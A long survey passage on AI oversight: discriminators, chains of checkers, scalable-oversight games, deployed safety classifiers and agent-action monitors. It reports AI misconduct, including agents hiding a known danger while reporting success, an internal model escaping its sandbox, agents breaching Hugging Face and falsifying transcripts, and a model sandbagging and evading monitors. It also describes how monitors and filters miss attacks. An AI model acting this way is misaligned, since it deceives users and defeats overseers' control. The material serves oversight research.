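*SEAM* (2026) measured how much the position of a crucial fact affects agents that fill in web forms. In one task, an agent books an MRI scan for a patient with a pacemaker, which could be dangerous. When the researchers showed models the relevant pages and asked them directly, models that reasoned first answered "stop" on 90–97% of the harmful tasks and 9–15% of harmless counterparts. When agents were about to confirm a booking, they answered "stop" on 29–45% of harmful tasks if the fact about the person was on the record in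 front of them, but on only 2–14% if they had read it in an email several screens earlier.

Some agents noticed the danger and went ahead anyway. In 81–87% of its harmful runs at its default setting, one model wrote down the conflict, then confirmed the booking and reported success without mentioning the conflict to the user. A separate discriminator could help with this failure because completing the booking is not its task, but it would still need access to the email. *TRACE* (2026) describes a common bottleneck for detectors on long tasks, which must find rare signs of danger in long, noisy records and may lose those signs when they summarise the records.

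If the agent has already begun the plan, a flag also has to come in time. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector with 847 hand-written patterns on records of coding agents. It flagged 86% of the harmful runs, but over three-quarters of its alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong. Only 23% of its detections came within three steps after the harm began, about the same as for alerts at random moments. The detector had mostly reacted to harmless code, which was not apparent from its high detection rate.

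### Training a model on its own refusals

A model that refuses a harmful request stated openly may still carry it out when the request is split across several turns. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, used this difference as a source of training labels. They took tasks from a set of multi-turn attacks, ran each attack on a model, and saved the conversation just before the model acted on the last request. Then they stated the whole task openly to the same model, sampled eight answers, and kept the proper refusals, which a second model checked.

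The researchers trained a small add-on to produce those refusals from the divided version. Before each action, it compresses the conversation into eight vectors and feeds them to the model, whose weights stay fixed. The final training set had only 36 examples of harmful tasks, plus 20 harmless ones to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour. The harmful examples all involved file management, so the researchers could test the result on 295 attacks that used other tools, such as databases and shopping sites.

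| Attacks that succeeded with unfamiliar tools | No defence | ToolShield | MAGE | ReDiR, the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.0% | 51.9% | 25.4% | 6.1% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 41.0% | 26.1% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 63.4% | 49.2% | 33.6% | 6.8% |

ToolShield gives the agent safety guidelines based on earlier tests of its tools. MAGE is closer to a discriminator, since a separate model records possible dangers and checks each action before the agent takes it. On 50 harmless tasks, MAGE caused unnecessary refusals in five and ReDiR in none, though with so few tasks ReDiR's true rate could still be nearly 6%. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports results for a further defence, which intervenes only when a run starts to drift towards harm. Across six models, it cut the average success rate of the same kind of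 attack from 84% to 25%, while ToolShield cut it to 55%.

The source of the labels seems to have mattered a lot. In a smaller test on Qwen3.5-9B, no attacks succeeded after training on that model's own refusals, but 37% succeeded after training on refusals from Kimi-K2.5. Dai and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily to reproduce answers it might have given anyway. If so, the most capable model available isn't necessarily the best one to write the labels.

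ReDiR did less well against attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the agent reads. It reduced the success rate of these attacks on Qwen3.5-9B from 20.7% to 13.1%, while MAGE reduced it to 1.2%. However, MAGE also made the agent complete fewer of its ordinary tasks, 69.1% instead of 83.5%.

Dai and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knew about the defence and tried to dilute the evidence with up to eight harmless requests. The attack success rate stayed between 7% and 10% on 30 tasks, but on the 10 file tasks, successful attacks rose from none to two or three. With so few tasks, that rise could be chance. The attacker also always added the same requests in the same order, and one that learned from its failures would be a much harder test.

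ReDiR also changes the generator's behaviour rather than giving operators an independent score. That suits the study, where the user is malicious and the model would refuse if it recognised the harm. It doesn't suit a model that is itself trying to get a harmful plan approved, because that model would already recognise the harm.

### Too long or too technical

Humans may be unable to check a plan because it is too long or because it is too technical, and these experiments are much better evidence about length. Anyone who sees the relevant steps side by side can understand why detergent doesn't belong in a coffee maker, so the checker's task is to find those steps among the others.

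The plans were short. Altaweel and colleagues counted a plan as hard if at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones, but an AI system managing a company's servers might take thousands of harmless steps between two harmful ones. Weaker judges missed more as the gaps grew, which is a reason to expect more misses in longer plans, but we can't calculate how many from these results.

People have trouble with short records too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants who oversaw AI agents ran tests and inspected the outputs, but missed silent defects because they never produced the evidence that would have exposed them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people who read a list of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A new display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them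 more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. A discriminator that gathered the relevant steps could therefore be useful well before plans become too difficult for people to understand.

The labelling problem recurs with technical plans. Altaweel and colleagues had to understand the harmful behaviours to write them, and Dai and colleagues had to understand each attack to state it openly.

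An exact simulator showed Tian and colleagues whether a plan failed, so they didn't need to understand why. No such simulator exists for a plan that would take years to carry out in the real world, so developers might use a learned world model to label plans instead. The planner could then exploit that model's errors, as it did on Wall, and a discriminator trained on those labels would learn to approve plans that exploit the errors.

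## Models and experiments in which one checker validates the next

When no person can label a plan, a discriminator might supply the label. People would validate a simple discriminator on plans they understand, that discriminator would validate a slightly more capable one, and so on until the last could judge plans far beyond anyone's understanding. This is a *chain of checkers*, and each step is a *level*. If people have ability H and each discriminator exceeds the one below it by a small amount ε, the discriminator at level n has ability H + nε. No checker has to judge anything more than ε above itself. Whether trust in the first discriminator justifies trust in the last is an open question.

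A suitable ε may not exist. Developers control how much computation goes into training, but not how much ability comes out, so ability could jump at some level and leave the checker below unable to judge the one above. If ε has to be tiny, the chain may need too many levels to be practical. More fundamentally, deceiving a checker may be easier than checking. People often can't tell whether someone less intelligent is lying unless they can collect evidence. If the same is true of AI systems, a checker could be fooled even by a slightly less capable target, yet the chain requires each checker to judge a more capable one.

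### Testing a checker once or checking every verdict

People could test a discriminator on many plans and then rely on it to validate the next one. Suppose they find that the first discriminator is wrong about at most 0.1% of a certain kind of plan. It then labels more plans of that kind, and the second discriminator disagrees with it on at most 0.1% of them. The second can be wrong only where the first is wrong or the two disagree, so its error rate is at most 0.2%. If each later discriminator also disagrees with the one before it on at most 0.1% of these plans, the tenth has an error rate of at most 1%.

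The limit holds only if every level judges the same kind of plan, in which case the first discriminator would have been enough. The chain is useful for plans that the first discriminator can't judge, and that discriminator's error rate on those plans might be 20% or 50%. Relying on a single test of a discriminator therefore means assuming that it will do as well on plans that nobody could use to test it.

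Some proposals for handing alignment research to AI systems in stages rely on a similar assumption. People would study how a successor system changes its views in response to new evidence. If it reasoned as well as the most reasonable people, and wasn't faking, they would trust it with questions they couldn't answer themselves. Critics ask what justifies extending trust from tasks that are easy to check to tasks that aren't. Defenders answer that good habits of reasoning carry over. That may be true of an honest system, but the chain of checkers was supposed to find out whether the system is honest.

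The alternative is for each checker to examine every verdict of the checker above it, including the reasons. This helps if a checker can follow reasons that it couldn't have found itself. A mistake would also affect only one plan, whereas a discriminator that people wrongly validated could keep making the same mistake until someone noticed. But every level has to work on every plan, and five minutes of human attention per plan would add up to about 83,000 hours for a million plans.

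### Oversight as a series of games

The undecidability argument about endless supervisors rules out a guarantee, but developers might accept a high probability that oversight succeeds. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) calculate this probability by treating each level as a game between an overseer and a more capable opponent that tries to defeat it. If the overseer wins, the opponent becomes the trusted overseer at the next level. They call this *nested scalable oversight*.

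Each player has an Elo rating, the kind of rating chess players use. The overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

An overseer wins 50% of the time when its rating equals its opponent's, 24% when its rating is 200 points lower, and 76% when it is 200 points higher. The whole chain succeeds only if every level does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each level.

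A model has separate ratings as an overseer and as an opponent, and both depend on its general ability. Engels and colleagues assume that each rating stays flat until the model is capable enough to play, rises linearly with general ability, and levels off once further ability no longer helps. The slope of the rising section is the number of rating points gained per point of general ability.

In one of their examples, both slopes are 1. The final opponent is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability but only 300 points above it in the game. An overseer therefore has a 200-point advantage in the game over an opponent of equal general ability. With n levels, each opponent is 500/n points above its overseer in general ability, so its lead in the game is 500/n − 200 points.

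| Levels | Opponent's lead in the game | Success at each level | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | −33 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | −75 | 61% | 14% |
| 10 | −150 | 70% | 3% |

Adding levels makes each one easier, but more of them have to succeed. Two levels are best here, but the gain over a single level is only three percentage points. Making ε very small doesn't help, because even against an opponent of equal ability the overseer wins only 76% of the time. If overseers had no advantage at equal ability, a single level would always be best.

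A dependable chain therefore needs games that strongly favour the overseer. For all ten levels to succeed together 95% of the time, each has to succeed about 99.5% of the time, which requires the overseer to lead by roughly 915 rating points at every level.

### Four oversight games

Engels and colleagues estimated the slopes by having language models play four games against each other. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a killer among them. In the debate game, the overseer judges which of two debaters is right without seeing the text they are arguing about. In Backdoor Code, the opponent hides a fault in a program that still passes its tests, and the overseer has to notice it. In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it, and another model narrates the results.

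They then calculated the best possible chain for a final opponent 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Success of the best chain |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Both sides improve, villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides improve, opponents faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Monitors improve, opponents hardly at all | 9.4% |

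A judge who guessed would be right half the time, so the figure for debate is less impressive than it looks. In an online summary, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the researchers add that success falls quickly towards zero when the gap exceeds about 1,000 points. In the full paper, debate is an exception, with its success rate settling near 50%.

These estimates are calculations, not results from running actual chains. Each model's general ability was measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and the ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377. A gap of 400 is wider than that range, so the estimates depend on the fitted lines continuing beyond the models tested.

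The results for Backdoor Code are weak evidence on whether deception improves faster than checking. More capable opponents produced more working backdoors, but those backdoors were no more likely to go undetected. Engels and colleagues warn that the backdoors were often obvious to people. They also instructed the models to deceive instead of training them to do so, and they consider their games much simpler than real oversight.

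### Independent levels and a single scale

Multiplying the success rates assumes that success at each level is independent. In the two-level example, each level succeeds 43% of the time, so the chain succeeds 18% of the time. Without independence, the chain's success rate could be anywhere from 0%, if the levels never succeed together, to 43%, if they always succeed or fail together. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence could make errors either compound or shrink. One reason to expect compounding is that a newly trusted overseer may have faults that the checker below it couldn't detect, and would then start the next game weaker than its rating indicates.

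A single rating also can't represent a checker with a specific weakness. The adversary that usually beat the Go program KataGo lost to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats easily. No set of Elo ratings fits that cycle, because each player would need a higher rating than the player it beats. A discriminator could similarly outperform every simpler checker on ordinary plans and still approve a harmful plan that one of them would reject.

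The calculation also applies a game about catching opponents to a problem that requires trusting them afterward. Villagers in Mafia remove the killer they find, but developers using a chain of checkers would have to repair the system they caught and then rely on it to oversee the next one. The attempted repair might only teach the system to hide the fault.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production. Evidence about actual chains therefore comes mostly from experiments with two or three levels.

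### Passing labels from weaker models to stronger ones

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) was an early test of training large models on labels written by smaller ones, using models from the GPT-4 family. The gap to be closed was the difference between the smaller model's score and the score the larger model would reach if trained on correct labels. The researchers measured the share of this gap that the larger model recovered when trained on the smaller model's labels. For example, if the smaller model scores 60%, and the larger model scores 70% with the smaller model's labels and would score 80% with correct ones, the larger model has recovered half of the gap.

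The students almost always outperformed their supervisors. On ordinary language tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, they recovered over 40% when the supervisor was only a little smaller, but almost nothing when it was much smaller. They recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

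The chess results suggested training in several small steps, so the researchers used the smallest model to label data for a slightly larger one, which labelled data for a third, which labelled data for the final student. This improved the results on chess considerably, especially for the largest students. In preliminary experiments, it helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on predicting people's preferences. Predicting preferences is the closest of these tasks to training a discriminator, so the lack of improvement is discouraging for a chain of checkers, although a single attempt with 2023 models isn't conclusive.

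Students also learned their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap in size was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it fitted the faulty labels more closely. Adding a term to the loss rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. For the smallest supervisor and largest student, this raised the typical share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. But the term helps only if the student's prediction is better than the label. If a student wrongly classified a kind of harm as acceptable, the term could reinforce that error even when the supervisor's label was correct.

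In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) examined where the gains come from in 180 training runs, in which student models learned from labels produced by smaller but specially trained supervisors. On average, the students' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, surpassing the supervisors' 79.2%. Students gained more when they and their supervisors made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for differences in accuracy. Some of the improvement came from facts or skills that only the supervisor had, so a student has less to gain from a supervisor with the same knowledge and skills.

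### Critiques of critiques

A chain that checks every verdict depends on verdicts being easier to judge than the original answers. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether this continues to hold as critiques pile up. In their first experiments, 32 people with bachelor's degrees worked on sets of 64 multiple-choice questions:

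1. Two people each answered a question and explained their reasoning.
2. Others compared the two answers, wrote a critique, and gave their own answer.
3. Others compared two critiques and answered again.
4. On two of the five sets, a further group compared two of these second-order critiques.

Everyone could see the work from the earlier stages. Accuracy on the mathematics questions rose from 66% for the original answers to 83%, 91% and 94% at successive stages. On the English reading questions, it rose from 49% to 58%, 61% and 67%.

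Later stages use more labour, so the researchers compared them with majority votes that took about the same total effort. On the mathematics questions, a vote among seven people would score 86% and a vote among three second-order critiques would score 91%, compared with 94% for the last stage. Having each stage check the one before therefore seems to improve accuracy more than the extra labour alone would, but the gap between 91% and 94% is fewer than two questions out of 64.

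The researchers then had two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 write the answers and critiques. People judged only the latest stage, on questions the models usually answered more accurately than the people did.

| Human accuracy | Working alone | With AI answers | With AI critiques | With critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B model | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72B model | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
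| English, 7B model | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72B model | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People did much better with AI answers than alone. Critiques of those answers helped further in three of the four cases, but adding critiques of the critiques made people less accurate in those same three. At that level, people were at most about four points more accurate than the model whose critiques they were reading, and in one case slightly less accurate. Wen, Lou and colleagues consider the results encouraging. The results support one or two levels of critique, but they don't show that each further level makes oversight easier.

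When models filled every role, the chain mostly repeated errors that the first two answers shared. The researchers tested Qwen2.5 14B and Gemma 2 9B on questions they often got wrong. Qwen's critiques gave the right answer 98% of the time when both original answers were correct, 56% when one was, and 1% when neither was. Two further rounds of critique left that last figure below 2%. Gemma recovered from two wrong answers 14% of the time in the first round but under 3% in the third. Newer models may be better critics, but adding levels of critique won't help if each level only chooses among the answers it receives.

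### A verifier and a meta-verifier

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used two levels of checking to train a model for mathematical proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians scored sample proofs, and training rewarded the verifier for matching their scores.

This reward had a weakness. The verifier could earn full marks by giving a bad proof the right score for faults it had made up. The researchers therefore trained a *meta-verifier*, which judges whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Mathematicians supplied the labels for this too, by rating the verifier's analyses. The verifier's new reward was

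reward = correct format × closeness to the experts' score × meta-verifier's rating

The verifier now gets little or no reward for an accurate score based on invented faults. On held-out proofs, the average rating of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed equally accurate. But the meta-verifier produced those ratings, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it, so some of the rise could be overoptimisation.

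As the proofs became harder, labelling them by hand took longer. In the last two rounds of training, the researchers replaced the mathematicians with an automatic procedure:

1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of a proof.
2. For each analysis that reports a fault, the meta-verifier gives several opinions, and the majority decides whether the analysis is valid.
3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score.
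4. If no analysis turns up a genuine fault, the proof gets full marks. The researchers discard unclear cases or send them to experts.

The meta-verifier examines only faults that the verifier has reported, so it can remove false alarms but can't find a fault that all of the verifier's analyses missed. Repeating the analysis protects against misses, but it doesn't help if the verifier can't recognise a certain kind of flaw at all.

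When experts graded its best proofs, the finished system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The proofs that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 of the system's own checks. On problems it did not fully solve, the system usually identified real faults in its work. These results are the best evidence in this section that a second level of checking can help train a useful checker.

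The work by Shao and colleagues is weaker evidence for a chain that extends beyond human judgment, because mathematicians could still evaluate the proofs and had labelled the data for both levels of checking. Shao and colleagues also trained one model to do both checking tasks and later merged it with the proof generator, so a blind spot could affect the proof, the check and the check of the check.

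Later work has used meta-verification more narrowly. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), the meta-verifier compares a verifier's output with experts' notes on the actual errors, and the result serves as a training reward. This is much easier than judging the output without notes, but it is impossible for a plan that has no such notes. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) uses meta-verification to produce training examples for NVIDIA's Nemotron model, but not when the finished model solves problems.

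### Errors that checkers share

Repeating mistakes would matter less if the checkers at different levels made different ones. Goel and colleagues measured how often two models agree beyond what their accuracy would predict. The basic form of their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two discriminators each miss 10% of harmful plans. If their misses were independent, both would catch 81% of the plans and both would miss 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5, and both miss 5.5% of the plans. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

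Across 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even though the researchers compared each model only with models from other developers. If this continues, checkers at the top levels of a chain will share the most errors, and people will be least able to notice them there.

Goel and colleagues also found that all nine models used as judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. The judges graded free-text answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, even though the smaller Qwen was right on 41% of the multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama on 51%. The study doesn't establish that similarity caused the higher scores, and it measured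 similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

Other studies disagree about how much the errors of today's models overlap. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of over 350 language models. On one set of benchmarks, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If mistakes were random on questions with four options, they would match a third of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make judgments. The two kinds tended to be wrong on the same cases, so passing cases from one judge to another gained little. Some of this overlap may reflect unclear instructions or disagreement among the human raters rather than a fault in the judges.

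*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) is more encouraging. It found that the errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 was often too strict, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. A low overlap doesn't prove that the checkers are independent, though. If overlap means the share of two models' combined errors that both make, two independent checkers would overlap by about 18% if each were wrong 30% of the time, and by about 5% if each were wrong 10% of the time. For catching harmful plans, the overlap in misses matters more than the overlap in all errors, because a strict checker's false alarms can lower the overall overlap without helping it catch anything.

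Before building a chain, developers could estimate how often a fault in one discriminator would escape the next. *Verification Mirage* (2026) describes a suitable test for models that answer questions about medical images. The test uses only answers known to be wrong, hides which model wrote each one, and compares how readily a checker accepts its own errors with how readily it accepts other models' errors. Developers could apply the same test to neighbouring levels of a chain, but they would still need answers already identified as wrong.

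### Chains of narrow discriminators

Each level in a chain of discriminators could answer a narrow question using the answers from the level below, instead of being more capable than the last. For a plan like the one at PocketOS, the first level could list everything a command would delete. The second could check whether each item has a copy on separate storage, and the third whether the company would lose any data it still needs. People could test all three on servers whose layout they knew, without trusting a checker more capable than themselves.

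Some recent verifiers answer a narrower question. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) checks images and marks where a fault is instead of describing it, so a simple rule can score its answer during training. Training the overall verdict and the location as separate goals worked better than combining them.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) compared an agent that checks proofs step by step with models that judge the whole proof. The agent found the fatal flaw in all ten invalid proofs and accepted eight of the eleven valid ones. The whole-proof judges missed the planted flaws and objected to valid proofs over trivial points. A simpler system that read one sentence at a time also failed, so splitting up the task isn't enough by itself. Because the test included only ten invalid proofs, the agent's true miss rate could be as high as 26%.

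False alarms add up across many narrow discriminators, as they do when a judge checks every step of a plan. More importantly, narrow discriminators cover only the harms somebody thought to check for. A chain that checks for lost data, or for whether every component works safely, would approve the design for the garage fusion generator. A discriminator would have to check what else people could do with the finished machine to catch the problem. That again requires a checker with broad knowledge, whose answers are hard to test.

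## Records of discriminators in use

Chains of checkers exist mostly in experiments, but single discriminators already protect widely used AI products. The products' developers publish how often these discriminators block something and, less frequently, how much they miss.

### Classifiers built from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen users' questions to its Claude models and the models' answers. Developers first write a "constitution", a set of rules on which content is allowed and which, such as help with chemical weapons, is forbidden. Language models then write examples of both kinds for the classifiers to learn from. Nobody has to label the examples one by one, because the developers request each one as either allowed or forbidden. To cover a new danger, developers can write new rules and repeat the process. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes doing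 this for dangerous chemistry.

Red-teamers, people who attack a system at its developer's request, then looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets forbidden answers to a wide range of questions. Anthropic reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of these attacks but refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. An updated version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and added 23.7% to the computing cost. The security vendor NeuralTrust reports that jailbreaks succeeded 4.4% of the time with the classifiers and 86% of the time without them. It also lists one universal jailbreak found in a live demonstration.

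The successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), works in two stages. A linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, screens every exchange. It passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it. According to United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*, the probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges. The whole system refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that it adds about 1% to the computation required.

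Out of a million exchanges, then, about 55,000 would reach the stronger classifier and 500 would end in a refusal. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the probe because users never see most of them. But the stronger classifier never checks an exchange that the probe doesn't flag, so the system misses at least as many harmful exchanges as the probe does.

Red-teamers spent 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the new system. None found a method that got it to answer all eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. NeuralTrust's figure of 0.005 serious weaknesses per thousand attempts amounts to about one in total. The 2022 injury classifier had a far worse record, but its test counted a single bad sentence as a failure.

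OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company automated part of the red-teaming by training Astra, its newest flagship model, against GPT-Red, a model that writes attacks. Astra resisted 99.79% of malicious instructions hidden in material it read, up from 96.23%. In a separate set of jailbreak tests, half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, and Astra still refused most of them. This is adversarial training at full scale, but it teaches the generator to resist outside attacks and doesn't train a discriminator to detect harmful plans from the generator.

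### Approving a coding agent's actions

Discriminators that judge actions are closer to the proposed discriminators for plans. Claude Code normally asks its user before it runs a command, and users accept 93% of these requests. In auto mode, which Anthropic describes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a classifier decides instead. Fixed rules allow actions such as reading files and editing the user's own project. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, judges everything else. The same model then reasons about each flagged action before deciding whether to block it.

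| | False alarms on 10,000 real actions | Misses on 52 real actions that went too far | Misses on 1,000 invented attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cleared about 95% of the false alarms, but it let through about one in nine of the overreaching actions the filter had caught. The 52 overreaching actions came from sessions in which an employee refused an action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any that nobody noticed. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 8% to 30%.

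In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. Much of its task is deciding whether the user authorised an action, which takes less knowledge than predicting the action's effects. The classifier might have stopped the PocketOS deletion without information about where the backups were, because deleting a volume went beyond what the agent had to do. But people can authorise plans they don't understand. The person in the fusion story asked for a generator, so a consent check would approve the design.

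A blocked agent can try something else, but auto mode stops it after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. If an agent kept proposing equally dangerous actions, each with an independent 17% chance of passing, there would be a 43% chance that at least one passed before three refusals in a row stopped it.

People can be much worse than the classifier at catching dangerous commands they aren't expecting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers had approved, which implies that the testers caught only six that it missed. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Willison points out that auto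 mode would still have let 11% of the commands through.

An outside stress test found a much higher miss rate. The testers wrote 128 requests for routine server work, such as cancelling a job, and varied how specific and how risky the requests were. Another Claude model, with human verification, judged which of the agent's 253 actions went too far. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 115 of the 142 actions that did (81%) and blocked 20% of the acceptable ones. Judging by the published figures, 51 of the misses never reached the classifier because the fixed rules had already let them through, and the classifier missed 70% of the excessive actions it did judge. The two tests used different actions, so this result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, but it makes that figure a poor guide to how auto mode handles vague requests.

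*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex works inside a sandbox, an isolated environment, and a separate agent reviews any action that would reach outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

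The reviewer missed 9.7% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, and 0.7% of cases in which hostile text tried to make it leak secrets or run an attacker's code. Including other kinds of attack raised the second figure to 9.8%, though the researchers thought most of the additional misses weren't serious. They give no miss rate for real traffic. The reviewer refused 0.9% of real requests that users had approved. This is the false-alarm rate only if the users were right to approve them, and Trębacz and colleagues say users sometimes approve commands without fully understanding the consequences. They also warn that the reviewer doesn't protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions.

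### Monitoring whole runs

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that judging one action at a time isn't enough for models that work for hours or days. An internal model, told to post its results only on Slack, got out of its sandbox after an hour of trying and published them on GitHub. On another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions through steps that could each look acceptable. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour. The company suspended use of the model and built a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it and alert the user.

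To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that every miss was of low severity, but it gives no rates. One miss was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill, which did no damage because it timed out. A severity rating that depends on such luck is a poor measure of how harmful the plan was. The replays also covered only failures that OpenAI already knew about.

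OpenAI added that it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access to the model several weeks earlier. It published this on 20 July 2026, the same day it found evidence that other OpenAI agents, running in security tests, had probably attacked another company.

### The Hugging Face incident

The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to have no route to the internet. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI reconstructed what its staff had noticed and what its monitoring had detected.

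| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no response |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to a security test, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
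| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs, and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | OpenAI reports no alert | Agents reached the internet and then broke into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

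Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew of its own part in it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. The 27 June alert was correct, but people didn't treat it as urgent, a kind of failure that a discriminator's miss rate doesn't include.

OpenAI also had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but these focused on employees' use of coding agents rather than on research tests. Blockchain News reports that the monitors covered over 99.9% of that coding traffic. This coverage was little help because the dangerous behaviour occurred outside that traffic.

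OpenAI claims that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. It also claims, based on preliminary experiments, that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. Both claims concern an incident that OpenAI had already studied in detail. Even with an earlier alert, somebody would still have had to decide to stop the tests. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

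Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two findings may concern different logs, but they suggest that any discriminator that reads transcripts needs ones the agent cannot edit.

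### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Blockchain News cites 2025 research in which monitors that could read a model's reasoning detected 95% of misbehaviour, compared with 60% for monitors that saw only final outputs. This advantage may be shrinking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

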